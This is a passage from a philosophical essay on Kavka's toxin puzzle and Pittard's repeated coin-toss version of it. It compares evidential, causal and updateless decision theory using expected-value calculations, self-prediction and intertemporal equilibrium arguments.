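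*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the recommendations but removing them from decision theory. The agent would drink out of something like cooperation with her past self, which she weighs separately from expected utility. This makes the advice easier to understand, since people sometimes feel that they owe something to their earlier plans. But the proposal fits the coin version poorly. Kavka's agent has at least received a million dollars because of what she intended the night before, whereas Pittard's agent, on heads, has received nothing, and her earlier self gains nothing if she drinks.

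### Who ends up richer

Suppose 1,000 updateless agents and 1,000 causal agents each accept the billionaire's offer once, and half the coins in each group land heads. Among the updateless agents, 500 fall ill at a total cost of $5 million and 500 win $1 million each. Together, the updateless agents come out $495 million ahead, or $495,000 per person, while the causal agents get nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this kind of result the most important argument for their theory, and think their other arguments depend on it for their force. They suggest it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from your children for fear that they would adopt the correct theory and do worse.

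The traditional answer is that some situations reward irrational people. Someone could reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that choosing this way is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical rule does badly nearly everywhere else. They add that a problem is unfair if it penalises people for *how* they decide, but not if the outcome depends only on what they do or would do. By this standard the billionaire's offer is fair, because he does not care which theory she follows and would pay a causal agent who drank for some reason of her own.

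Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is hard to state precisely what makes a decision problem fair. Suppose someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of a functional agent does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the functional agent can never escape it. Schwarz doubts that functional agents always come out ahead by any neutral standard. A causal decision theorist could say that the result of drinking also depends on how the coin landed, which the agent does not control.

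Schwarz also argues that success depends on which agents one compares. Among people whose coin landed heads, those who refuse are always $10,000 better off than those who drink. People whose coin landed tails have no choice to make. So drinking is never the more profitable option for anyone who faces the choice, even though people who would drink are much richer on average. Nesov made a related remark about his own problem. He said the LessWrong slogan that rationalists should win could be a reason *not* to pay, because the person whom Omega asks for $100 does worse by paying.

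Schwarz concedes that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better over their lives if they followed functional decision theory. He thinks a better test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but admits he cannot prove this.

He adds that an engineer who wanted successful agents could give them different desires instead of a different decision theory. A causal agent with a strong sense of pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and others can foresee this. Likewise, a causal agent who cared enough about steadfastness, as Sobel imagined, would drink on heads and receive the million on tails, so she would do as well financially as an updateless agent. Her success would show that her desires were profitable in this setting, but few people would take it as evidence about which decision theory is correct.

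The average of $495,000 is thus a good reason to want to be someone who would drink, and causal decision theorists can accept this. It is a reason to drink on heads only if the agent should ignore how the coin landed, which is the point in dispute. If the coin is tossed only once, she has no later rounds in which to recover her loss. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that even a causal agent might have a reason to pay if Omega kept returning, because paying now would improve the agent's chance of winning $10,000 in the next round.

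## How is the offer repeated, and why does evidential decision theory then drink?

Pittard needed an offer that recurs because the God of his theological problem faces the same kind of choice over and over. A theodicy is an attempt to show how God can be good and just although the world contains so much evil. Many theodicies appeal to free will, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* points out, God could let people choose badly and then prevent the worst of the harm. On the Responsibility Theodicy, God holds back so that people like Lola can be responsible for people like Cyril, but once Lola has kept quiet about the rotten plank, letting Cyril fall no longer has any point. Pittard considered several solutions. God might make intervention impossible in advance, but perhaps an omnipotent being cannot do that. God might promise not to intervene, but no good person would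 hold God to such a promise. Interfering with the laws of nature might be bad in itself, but it is hard to believe that this would always be worse than the evil it prevented. Pittard found it more promising that Lola's choice is one of very many, since God might have a reason to hold back in her case if doing so had some bearing on what God would do in the others.

### The terms

In the repeated offer, the billionaire plays the coin version with the agent "some large but indefinite number of times". The coin is tossed anew each round. On heads, she gets the vial and no money. On tails, she gets $1,000,000 if and only if she would have drunk on heads. She knows these terms and expects many rounds, but never knows which round will be the last. In Pittard's version, the toxin causes only a minute's nausea. The test is harder if it causes a day's illness that she would pay $10,000 to avoid.

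The quotations come from Pittard's pre-refereed draft, and according to the draft, the final version contains non-trivial changes. Like the draft, the published article's abstract claims that standard causal decision theory does not handle the repeated case adequately.

These terms reward her for what she would do, whereas Kavka's reward an intention. On tails, she gets nothing if she sincerely intends to drink but would lose her nerve, and she gets the million if she would drink, even if she has never thought about it.

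The repeated offer also differs in that the agent may have many payments still to come when she decides whether to drink, while Kavka's agent has none. None of these later payments depends directly on her drinking this vial, because when the coin lands tails, the billionaire considers only what she would have done in that round. They therefore give her a reason to drink now only if her present choice is connected with what she would do later. For an evidential decision theorist, it is enough if her present choice is evidence of what she would do later.

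### The evidential argument

Suppose the first toss lands heads. Any later heads will put the agent in a situation like this one in every relevant respect. Pittard assumes that only one choice is rational there, and that the agent knows she will always choose rationally. So whatever she does now, she would also do later. If she drinks, she will collect $1,000,000 on every later tails, whereas if she refuses, she will never collect anything. Learning that she had drunk would be far better news, so under evidential decision theory she drinks.

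How strong does the evidence have to be? Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. The chance that at least two more rounds follow is then δ², the chance of at least three is δ³, and so on, so the expected number of further rounds is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

Each further round, like the single toss, is worth (M − c)/2 = $495,000 to someone who would drink and nothing to someone who would refuse. Writing L for the value of all the further rounds to someone who would drink in them,

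L = (δ/(1 − δ))·(M − c)/2

V(drink) = −c + P(would drink later | drinks now)·L

V(refuse) = P(would drink later | refuses now)·L.

Let ρ be the difference between the two conditional probabilities. The agent drinks if

c < ρ·(δ/(1 − δ))·(M − c)/2.

If δ is 0.9, she can expect nine further rounds, which are worth $4,455,000 to a drinker. On Pittard's assumptions ρ is 1, so drinking is worth $4,445,000 and refusing is worth nothing. But she should drink as long as ρ exceeds about 0.0022, that is, if drinking makes it more than about 0.22 percentage points likelier that she would drink later.

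| Chance of another round (δ) | Expected further rounds | Their value to a drinker | ρ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | $55,000 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $495,000 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 9 | $4,455,000 | 0.0022 |
| 0.99 | 99 | $49,005,000 | 0.0002 |

If δ is zero, the offer reduces to the single toss and she refuses. The calculation assumes that δ stays the same from round to round, so that the future looks the same to her every time the coin lands heads. It also assumes that the billionaire never misjudges her, but the result depends little on this. If he were right only 60 per cent of the time and δ were 0.9, drinking would still be better whenever ρ exceeded about 0.012.

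An evidential agent does not need to pay to keep the bank closed in the repeated offer, because future rounds have no bank statement yet.

### Good news and more money

The argument requires the agent to predict her later choices from her present one. Isaacs and Levinstein use the same kind of prediction in their counterexample, in which a captive sees a warning light in two rounds. The light is right 90 per cent of the time, and when he sees red he can pay $1 to make it show red in any later round, whatever the truth. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he cannot tell which round he is in.

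If he doesn't pay, a red light means he has a 90 per cent chance of being tortured. If he is someone who pays, the red light he sees may be one he rigged earlier, so his chance of being tortured is somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent. An evidential agent therefore pays. Isaacs and Levinstein consider it ordinary enough for someone to know how he would behave in a given situation, and they note that the case also works if he is less than certain.

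People who would drink in every round end up with more money than people who would always refuse. This answers a critic who could say that the toxin agent makes herself ill just to think better of her prospects, much as the captive pays to rig the light. Half of all captives will be tortured whether or not they pay, because the coin is fair and rigging the light doesn't affect it. Predicting his own choices isn't the captive's mistake, so the toxin agent is entitled to predict hers.

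The critic still has a point about the act of drinking. Pittard grants that the evidential argument would be unaffected if the billionaire reset the agent's brain after every round, so that drinking now could not influence what she did later. Anyone who thinks that a reason to act must be a reason to bring something about will not accept such an argument, even if agents who drink end up richer.

### What a refusal would show

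Evidential decision theory also faces an internal difficulty. To work out ρ, the agent has to know how likely she would be to drink later if she refused now. If she is certain that drinking is the rational choice and that she will choose rationally, refusing has a probability of zero. The usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so the probability she needs is undefined.

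Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, avoid this problem by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every act some chance. They say she could not deliberate about an act with no chance of happening. Suppose, then, that she thinks there is a tiny chance she will refuse. What should she conclude if she does?

She might conclude from refusing that she had suffered a lapse. Pittard takes this view near the end of his draft, where he says that an agent who left the toxin while temporarily irrational would still drink in later rounds, provided her rationality was fully restored. She is then practically certain to drink later whether or not she drinks now, so ρ is close to zero, and she should refuse and save the $10,000.

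She might instead conclude that her reasoning had favoured refusing. It would then favour refusing in later rounds too, so ρ would be close to 1 and she should drink. The evidential argument depends on this interpretation, because it includes the claim that if she does not drink now, she will receive nothing in future.

Pittard does not contradict himself here, because the remark about lapses belongs to his own account of why she should drink, which assumes she has already worked out what is rational. She can go through the evidential argument while she is still working that out, when a refusal would be evidence of how her reasoning had ended. If she becomes certain that drinking is the only rational choice, a refusal could only be a lapse, and the evidential reason for drinking disappears. So an agent who is certain that evidential decision theory recommends drinking would find that it recommends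 refusing.

The opposite conclusion, that refusing is rational, does not undermine itself like this. If she is certain of it, she will regard drinking as a lapse that is no evidence about later rounds, so she will still have no reason to drink.

A little doubt about what her considered judgement favours is enough to restore the argument. Suppose that if it favours drinking, she drinks except for lapses on 1 per cent of occasions, and that if it favours refusing, she always refuses. With δ at 0.9, she should drink at the first heads as long as she thinks the probability that it favours refusing is more than about 1 in 44,000. She would be rash to set the probability any lower, given how long philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem.

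### Whether the evidence wears out

The agent's doubt about herself has to last, though. She is paid in later rounds only if she would still drink in them, and by then she will know more about herself. Each drink is evidence of what she would do, and so is each payment, since the billionaire pays only if she would have drunk.

Two illustrations, neither of them Pittard's, show how differently this can turn out. In both, δ is 0.9.

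In one, she predicts her choices purely from her record. She thinks that she has some fixed chance of drinking whenever she faces the toxin, and to begin with she considers every value of that chance equally likely. After n drinks and no refusals, the probability that she would drink on a later occasion is (n + 2)/(n + 3) if she drinks now, and (n + 1)/(n + 3) if she refuses. Hence

ρ = 1/(n + 3).

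At the first vial the two probabilities are two thirds and one third, and drinking is clearly better. After each drink, one more choice makes less difference to what she expects of herself. She stops after 443 drinks. By then her record gives her a 99.8 per cent chance of drinking the next vial, and she leaves it because her record is so good. She never starts again, because ρ depends only on how many choices she has made and keeps shrinking.

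This has almost no practical importance, because a series with δ at 0.9 has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of lasting 443 rounds. If δ were higher, the series would probably last longer, but she would still be unlikely to reach the stopping point, because more money would be at stake and she would stop later. With δ at 0.99, she would go on for 4,898 drinks.

The other illustration is closer to Pittard's assumption that only one choice is rational. At the start, she thinks it equally likely that her reasoning favours drinking and that it favours refusing. Whichever it favours, it favours the same thing in every round, and she acts against it on 1 per cent of occasions. The link between her present choice and her later ones begins much stronger than in the previous case, and then it collapses:

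| Earlier drinks | Chance she would drink later, if she drinks now | Chance she would drink later, if she refuses now | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.02% | 1.98% | $4.28 million |
| 1 | 98.99% | 50.00% | $2.18 million |
| 2 | 99.00% | 98.02% | $43,700 |
| 3 | 99.00% | 98.99% | $445 |

She drinks three times. At the fourth vial, a refusal would almost certainly be a lapse, and $445 is not worth a day's illness, so she refuses. An average series has ten rounds and about five vials, so she will quite often get this far. Her refusal brings back just enough doubt for her to drink the fifth vial, after which she refuses the sixth, and so on. She ends up drinking every other vial, and if she noticed this, she would have to give up her belief that she goes against her own reasoning once in a hundred times.

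The evidential argument is therefore strongest on the first toss, which is where Pittard states it. The first drink is such strong evidence because of the assumption that there is one rational choice and that the agent nearly always makes it. The same assumption means that a few drinks are enough to show which choice is rational.

Her later drinks could keep their significance if a refusal might be the start of a lasting change of mind. Someone who has gone running every morning for ten years and stays in bed today may be tired, or may have given up running. Ten years of running make both unlikely, but they do not show which better explains a morning in bed. Similarly, a long record of drinking need not mean that a refusal would be only a lapse. If the agent thinks the chance that a refusal now would mark a permanent change is more than about 1 in 445, she should drink, and this is as true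 at the hundredth vial as at the first.

Most people could easily believe that about themselves. It is harder to believe of the perfectly rational agent Pittard describes, because she learns nothing between one heads and the next that bears on whether to drink, and so has no apparent reason to change her mind. In Kavka's case with the bank closed, drinking was evidence of payment only for an agent who doubted that her reasons fully explained her choices. The evidential case for drinking in the repeated offer is also more secure for someone who is a little unpredictable.

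### Single acts and whole plans

An agent with many choices ahead of her could also treat her plan for all of them as evidence. Everitt and colleagues found that evidential decision theory can be extended to sequences of choices in either way, and that the two versions sometimes lead to different choices. They studied agents, particularly artificial ones, that are part of the environment they act on. In their model, the agent acts, observes something, and acts again. A state hidden from the agent influences both its actions and its observations. For the toxin agent, this state would include whatever about her would make her drink or refuse.

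Let h be everything that has happened so far, a her present act, e what she observes next, and π her plan for every situation that might arise later. An *action-evidential* agent predicts what she will observe using

P(e | h, a),

and a *policy-evidential* agent uses

P(e | h, a, π).

Everitt and colleagues describe the first as updating on "what I do next" and the second as updating on "the kind of agent I am".

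They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and he may later come across a kitten. Under both versions of the theory he would not stroke it, because stroking it would be a sign that he was infected. The action-evidential agent pays the doctor, since he has not yet met a kitten and so has no evidence that he is healthy. The policy-evidential agent does not pay, because he takes the fact that he would not stroke a kitten as a sign of good health.

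In the repeated offer, an action-evidential agent reasons as already described. She treats her choice about the current vial as evidence, and she drinks if ρ is large enough. Her earlier choices are part of h, so her current choice can provide less evidence as they accumulate.

A policy-evidential agent may leave this vial, although she might be expected to be even keener to drink. Always drinking is better than always refusing by $4,445,000, but she could also leave this vial and drink all the later ones. The later payments depend on what she would do in later rounds, and under this plan she would drink. If she treats the plan as settling that, it is worth the full $4,455,000, which is $10,000 more than always drinking. Her plan for later vials reassures her about the money, so she avoids the illness this time. Similarly, the other agent's plan for the kitten reassured him about the parasite,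 so he avoided the fee.

She would reason the same way the next time the coin landed heads, and the time after that. Everitt and colleagues require a plan to be *time consistent*, which means that at every stage the agent must still prefer the act the plan prescribes, taking the rest of the plan as given. They use this requirement to answer a worry that someone might make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rained. She would not do it once it was raining, so she cannot count on the plan.

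The requirement excludes a plan to start drinking at the next vial. It also excludes always drinking, because whenever the coin lands heads she would prefer to skip the vial in front of her. If she plans always to refuse, she never has a reason to depart from the plan, since a single drink would make her ill and change nothing she expects later. So the policy-evidential agent never drinks and never receives any money.

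That result depends on her treating the plan as settling what she would do. If the plan is only partial evidence about the hidden state, the vial in front of her can add to that evidence, and she may still drink. Everitt and colleagues assume a lifetime of fixed length, whereas the toxin agent does not know how many rounds there will be. But if the chance of another round is constant, she compares the same plans in the same way each time the coin lands heads.

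Pittard discusses a similar temptation to skip one particular toxin. He answers that any reason to skip this one would also be a reason to skip each of the others, so her plan would really be never to drink. If so, she can only plan to drink every time or never, and she should drink every time. This restriction on plans is sensible, but it comes from a view about acting consistently, not from evidential decision theory, under which any plan that is good enough news would do. An updateless agent does not need the restriction because she chooses her policy before any coin has landed, when she has no vial in front of her to treat as an exception.

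Everitt and colleagues prove that the two versions are the same for causal decision theory. A causal agent does not treat her acts as evidence about the hidden state, whether she considers one act or a whole plan. Any reason she has to drink in the repeated offer must come from how drinking now would affect her later choices.

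## Can a causal decision theorist find a reason to drink in the repeated offer?

Pittard presents an argument that drinking on heads would not change a causal agent's later choices, and then looks for a way around it.

### Refusing, whatever she does later

Suppose the coin lands heads a second time. Pittard reasons that if the agent is rational, her decision will depend only on the advantages and disadvantages of drinking at that point. The second vial would make her just as ill whether or not she drank the first, and just as many rounds would remain. Her first drink therefore doesn't affect her second choice. The same goes for every later vial, so drinking now only makes her ill.

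The argument fits an assumption of classical decision theory that Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, calls the historical separability of preferences. On this assumption, a rational agent considers only the utilities she assigns at the moment of choice. Any memory of resolving to drink every vial does not count in favour of drinking this one.

It is convenient to speak of the agent at each vial as a separate "self". If the chance of another round is 0.9, a self who faces a vial has these prospects:

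| | Her later selves would drink | Her later selves would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks now | $4,445,000 | −$10,000 |
| She refuses now | $4,455,000 | $0 |

She does not need to know which column she is in, because refusing is $10,000 better in both. Each later self will face the same table and reach the same conclusion. She is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with her later selves. They all refuse and win nothing, although each of them, including her, would have preferred a series in which they all drank.

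The repeated offer differs from the usual prisoner's dilemma in one way. Each self benefits greatly from later selves' readiness to drink, but she has no direct way to reward them, since drinking her own vial does nothing for them.

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, discusses an everyday version in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007). A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. Lecture audiences agree that she then has no reason to turn the cigarette down, and they say the same if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Abstaining seems worth the effort only if her future smoking is in doubt and today's choice could affect it. According to Pittard's argument, the toxin agent is in the same position as the smoker who has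 heard from the angel.

### An endorsement that lasts

Pittard tentatively suggests that drinking now could cause the agent to drink later, and he argues for this in two steps.

The first step is that a fully rational agent who decides on reflection to follow a plan also endorses following an equivalent plan in every situation she regards as relevantly similar. Relevantly similar situations share the features that gave her sufficient reason to follow the plan. The plan need not be a single act. A tennis player who answers a deep cross-court shot with another may be following a plan of usually doing so, sometimes hitting down the line, and very occasionally playing a drop shot.

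The second step is that the endorsement can persist after the act. If nothing changes the agent's outlook or dispositions, the endorsement may cause her to follow the same plan in the next similar situation. By deciding to drink the first vial, she may therefore make it true that she would drink later ones, in which case the billionaire will pay her on tails. In the evidential argument, her choice only had to indicate what she would do later, whereas here it helps cause it.

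But Pittard concedes that a standard causal decision theorist, who judges an act by the difference it makes, will be unmoved. He compares the agent to a gardener whose plants need water before tomorrow's heat. Watering them this afternoon would cause them to have water in time, but if the gardener knows that it will rain tonight, she knows they would have it anyway. Today's endorsement likewise makes no difference to whether the agent drinks later vials. If her reasons will be enough to make her drink, she will do so without the endorsement. If they will not be enough, a rational agent would hardly drink for the sake of an old endorsement.

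Pittard responds by denying that a reason for acting has to make a difference, and he supports this with an example he calls the Button Game. A causal decision theorist cannot accept his claim without giving up the standard theory.

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* also has the agent take more into account, by including her own present and future decisions in her causal model. It applies this idea to the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem. In the repeated offer, a fuller model gives a causal agent a reason to drink only if, in that model, refusing now would cause her to choose differently later.

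### Habit and self-knowledge

For an ordinary person, drinking now probably does raise the chance of drinking later. After one day's illness, she may find the second vial easier to face, and after several she may drink without thinking about it. The evidential agent's condition for drinking then applies to a causal agent too, with the effect of drinking now on her chance of drinking later replacing the evidential link ρ. If δ is 0.9, raising that chance by about 0.22 percentage points in all later rounds is again enough. Even if the effect lasted only one round, that round would be worth 0.9 × $495,000 = $445,500 to a drinker, so an effect of 2.2 percentage points would be enough.

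A human who follows causal decision theory should therefore probably drink the first vial. When she stopped to think about it, she would also have a reason to keep up the habit, provided she expected to choose out of habit on at least some later occasions. This doesn't break the billionaire's rules, but Pittard described a perfectly rational agent, who weighs the pros and cons afresh each time and so isn't influenced by habit.

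Ainslie thinks people influence their later choices in a more reflective way, through willpower, which he takes to consist in seeing a present choice as a test case for similar choices to come. He starts from evidence that people discount delayed rewards steeply at short delays and gently at long ones, so they prefer a small reward to a larger, later one when the small reward is close. This temporary preference weakens when they choose for a whole series at once. In a 2001 experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, students chose each week for five weeks between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one a week later. They picked the larger sum substantially more often if they had to choose for all five weeks together, and they also picked it more often if the experimenters merely suggested that this week's choice might indicate their future choices.

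Ainslie regards the effect of that suggestion as encouraging but not as proof that willpower depends on self-prediction. Introspection does not help much either. When he interviewed people trying to break a bad habit, almost as many denied as agreed that backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow.

Ainslie applies the theory to Kavka's puzzle through a story about a mediocre film actor who has to look terrified in a scene set just before a toboggan run. The actor cannot fake the fear, so he signs up to do the run himself, though he could let a stuntman take over once the scene is finished. Ainslie argues that the actor can sincerely intend to do the run only if he stakes something on it, and that the only thing he has to stake is his ability to believe his own intentions in later frightening situations.

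That solution does not fit Kavka's own case. As Pittard notes, Kavka stipulated that nothing significantly bad would follow from going back on the intention, and losing faith in one's own resolutions would be a significant loss. The repeated offer needs no such extra stake, because the agent's future winnings already depend on what she would do.

In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, subjects kept their hands in cold water for longer if they believed that doing so indicated a strong heart. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare raise the worry that if someone knows she is doing this to get evidence of a strong heart, it is no longer good evidence. The notes suggest that resisting temptation may be different, because a person who refrains from smoking in order to see herself as someone who can refrain really has refrained.

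In the same way, someone who drinks to see herself as a drinker has drunk. But the toxin agent needs to know whether she would drink the next vial, and having drunk this one does not by itself give a causal agent a reason to drink again. If she became confident that she would drink later whatever happens, she would be like the smoker whom the angel has reassured, and would not drink the vial in front of her. Self-knowledge gives her a reason to drink only if she thinks that refusing would spoil her record and that somebody will act on that record.

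### A billionaire who goes by the record

The billionaire himself could act on the agent's past choices. Suppose he has no brain scanner and isn't especially good at judging people. When the coin lands tails, he pays the agent if she drank the last vial he offered her.

Drinking then causes the agent to earn money in later rounds. With δ at 0.9, the chance that another round follows and comes up tails is 0.45, the chance of two tails in a row is 0.45², and so on, so she can expect 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, payments before the next heads. Drinking therefore earns her about $818,000 on average, while she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. It is worthwhile whenever δ is above about 0.02.

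A causal decision theorist can accept this, but it is a different offer. This billionaire pays for what the agent has done, whereas Kavka's pays for an intention and Pittard's pays for what the agent would have done. The puzzle disappears because drinking is now a way to earn the money.

Central banks are in much the same position as Kavka's agent. Money and Banking's *time consistency a primer* explains that a promise of stable prices can persuade firms and workers to set steady prices and wages. A policymaker with a short horizon is then tempted to ease policy and boost the economy. The bank benefits from what people expect it to do, and Kavka's agent benefits from what she intends to do. Both get the benefit before they act, and would then gain by doing something else. If people can foresee this, they will not believe the bank's promise.

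Nobody can scan a central banker's brain, so people judge the bank's intentions by its record. In Robert Barro and David Gordon's 1983 model, if the bank creates more inflation than it promised, the public expects high inflation for one period and then trusts the bank again. The prospect of losing that trust keeps inflation lower than it would otherwise be, but still above the ideal rate.

*Credible Reforms* (Xandri, 2013) models a government with little credibility that tries to convince the public that a reform has removed its temptation to break promises. The government can build a reputation through repeated dealings, but how this happens is extremely sensitive to the model's assumptions.

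Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses repeated games to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He starts from Lewis's demonstration that the problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box is the cooperative move. Using results from game theory, he concludes that one should take both boxes if the game is played once, but only one box if it is repeated an indefinite number of times. On his account, both answers can seem right because Nozick's story doesn't make clear which game the agent is playing.

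Schmidt-Petri's conclusion is an attractive model for the toxin offer because it would let a causal decision theorist refuse a single vial but drink a series of them. But game theory shows only that cooperation can be stable when a prisoner's dilemma recurs indefinitely, and constant defection is stable too. Schmidt-Petri also treats the predictor as a second player who has payoffs of his own and can respond to what the first player has done. Pittard's billionaire has no payoffs and applies the same rule in every round, however the agent has behaved before, so only the agent herself can respond to a refusal.

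### Later selves who go by the record

Suppose she plans to drink every vial as long as she has drunk all the earlier ones, and to refuse every vial once she has refused one. If she drinks now, she becomes ill but can still look forward to the later rounds. If she refuses now, she will refuse later as well, and the billionaire, who can tell what she would do, will never pay her again. She does at least as well by drinking if

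c ≤ (δ/(1 − δ))·(M − c)/2.

With the usual figures, δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 20,000/990,000, or about 0.0202, so δ must be at least about 0.02. A 2 per cent chance of another round is therefore enough to justify a day's illness. An evidential agent with ρ at 1 faces the same condition, but for the causal agent the connection is causal, since refusing now would cause her to refuse later.

Game theorists call a set of plans an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only her own. Here the players are the agent's successive selves. None of them gains by refusing if no earlier self has refused. After a refusal, none gains by drinking, because later selves would refuse anyway. Since no self gains by departing from the plan after any possible history, the plan is a "subgame perfect" equilibrium. The series must be open-ended, because the agent would have no reason to drink in a known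 last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Otherwise the plan is consistent with both Kavka's prohibitions and Pittard's terms. Nobody binds the agent or offers her outside incentives, the billionaire still pays for what she would do, and each drink has good expected effects.

Pittard overlooks this possibility in his argument for refusing. Under this plan, her first choice changes the benefits of drinking the second vial, even though the vial is just as unpleasant either way. Those benefits include the effect on her choices about later vials, which depends on whether her record is clean. Denying that her first choice can matter in this way means assuming that her later selves ignore what she has done. Pittard makes the same assumption when he says that an agent who left one vial undrunk in a moment of irrationality would go back to drinking afterwards.

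The plan also gives Pittard's endorsement a possible role. He conceded that the endorsement makes no difference because the agent's later reasons would settle the matter by themselves. But if it is reasonable for her to drink when she expects her later selves to go by the record, and to refuse when she doesn't, her reasons can't settle the matter until she has some expectation about what her later selves will do. An endorsement at the first vial might give her that expectation.

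Ainslie describes a similar game for a lecture audience. He goes along the rows and asks each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating earns a dime for everyone in the room, including the player, while defecting earns a dollar for the player alone. The game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if at least ten later players cooperate because she did. This could happen if they take her move as a sign of how the rest of the game will go. After several people in a row have cooperated, a player may worry that defecting would end the run.

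Each player in this game has only one turn, so no one retaliates out of spite. Later players defect after a defection only because it makes them expect less from the players still to come. But when Ainslie tried the game on lecture audiences and on residents of substance-abuse programmes, their awareness of the social situation greatly affected their choices. The game illustrates how one choice could influence a series of choices, but his trials do not measure the strength of that influence.

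Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, objects to the idea, which she finds in McClennen and in a similar form in Ainslie, that a person's successive selves cooperate. She argues that the later self never agreed to the scheme, because that self did not exist when the earlier one made it. The later self is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field. He may think it would be nice to return the favour, but he is not irrational if he doesn't. Thoma also points out that a tempted person will always prefer a policy of resisting every time except this one.

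The first objection does not affect the plan to go by the record, because the plan involves no agreement or favours. A self who drinks is protecting her own share of the future money, not repaying an earlier self. The objection about exceptions is more serious, because the agent may reasonably doubt that one refusal would lead to others. If it would, she could not make a single exception and still get the future money.

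### Why punish a lapse?

Suppose the agent has left one vial undrunk and now faces another. Her plan tells her to refuse this vial and all later ones, giving up prospects worth $4,445,000. It is hard to see why she would, since everything ahead of her is exactly as it was before the lapse. She could decide to forget the lapse and start a new record, and none of her later selves would want to go back to refusing for ever. She could do this more easily than the players in Ainslie's audience, because she makes all the choices herself, while each of them has to guess what a roomful of strangers will do after a defection. But if she would forgive herself tomorrow, refusing to drink today would not lose her the later prospects, so the plan gives her no reason to drink.

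Economists have met this problem in models of people whose preferences change over time. In *Reconsideration-Proofness*, Kocherlakota (1996) proposed a stricter test than subgame perfection. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, describes the test as a refinement for settings with no final period. Roughly, an equilibrium passes if it is worth the same to the agent after every history and no other equilibrium with this property is worth more. If her prospects were worse after one history than after another, she could act as if the better history had occurred, since nothing else would differ between the two. In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, Geir Asheim (1997) likewise considered revisions that a present self makes together with her later selves, as well as those she could make alone.

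The plan to refuse forever after one lapse fails Kocherlakota's test. When facing a vial, a self with a clean record values the plan at $4,445,000, while one who has already refused a vial values it at nothing. A milder plan, in which the agent refuses one more vial after a lapse and then goes back to drinking, does much better. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public forgives a central bank in a similar way.

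The milder plan still gives her a strong reason to drink. If she refuses now, it will be true until the next heads that she would refuse, so the billionaire will pay nothing on any tails before then. With δ at 0.9, this costs her about $818,000 on average. In return she avoids one illness now and possibly another at the next vial, which saves her at most $20,000 in total.

It also explains why a later self would carry out the punishment. When the next vial arrives, the rounds in which she lost money are over. She only has to leave that vial undrunk, which saves her $10,000, and resume drinking at the following one. She gives up no money of her own, because the loss fell on the self who lapsed.

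Under the milder plan, she is $10,000 better off facing a vial just after a lapse than with a clean record, so with a clean record she would like to pretend that she had just lapsed. A small lottery would remove this advantage. Each time she leaves a vial as a punishment, she would draw lots, with a 1.2 per cent chance that she must leave the next one too. The lottery would cost her 0.012 × $818,000, or about $10,000, which is what she saves by not drinking. Her prospects would then be the same at every vial, whatever she had done before, and no other plan with this property is worth more. If she can reconsider only when she has a vial in front of her, the plan passes Kocherlakota's test.

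The plan fails if she can also reconsider before a toss. After a lapse, she would then want to cancel the punishment, because she might be about to lose a million dollars on tails. No plan that involves drinking could pass this version of the test. She has a reason to drink only if refusing would make her later prospects worse, and the test requires her prospects before the next toss to be equally good whether she drinks or refuses.

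But all she can do before a toss is resolve to drink after all, and a causal agent gives no weight to that resolution when the coin lands heads, which is why she could not profit from a single toss. A defender of the plan can therefore say that cancelling the punishment would achieve nothing. A critic can answer that a past lapse in itself gives her no more reason to act than a past resolution does, so it is odd for her to respond to the lapse but not the resolution. Either affects what she should do only if she expects it to affect what she will do later.

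Causal decision theory does not determine whether the agent should expect her later choices to depend on her record. If she is sure that they will ignore it, she should refuse the first vial, and her expectation will be correct. If she is sure that they will depend on it, she should drink, and her expectation can also be correct. Two agents might follow the theory without error and differ only in this expectation. With δ at 0.9, the one who drinks would end up $4,950,000 richer on average.

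## Does the repeated offer show that causal decision theory is wrong?

Pittard grants that the causal argument for refusing every vial is powerful. He responds by arguing against a principle it depends on, using a different case in which two people each have a button to press.

### Goods that will come anyway

According to Pittard's **Difference-Making Principle**, if an agent is certain that something good would come about whether or not she contributed to it, its goodness gives her no reason to contribute. For example, Pittard's gardener knows that it will rain tonight, so she need not water her plants.

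The principle follows from the causal formula, U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K). If the agent is certain that she will receive a million dollars whatever she does, the million is part of u(A, K) for every act A and every hypothesis K to which she gives nonzero probability. It raises the value of all her acts by the same amount, so it cannot make one act better than another.

A causal decision theorist who tried to avoid the objection by counting what an act causes, instead of the difference it makes, would be departing from the theory as its founders understood it. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow reviews their work, from Robert Stalnaker to James Joyce, and finds that nearly all of them defined the value of an act by what would happen if the agent did it. The one exception, Brian Skyrms, accepted a restatement in those terms.

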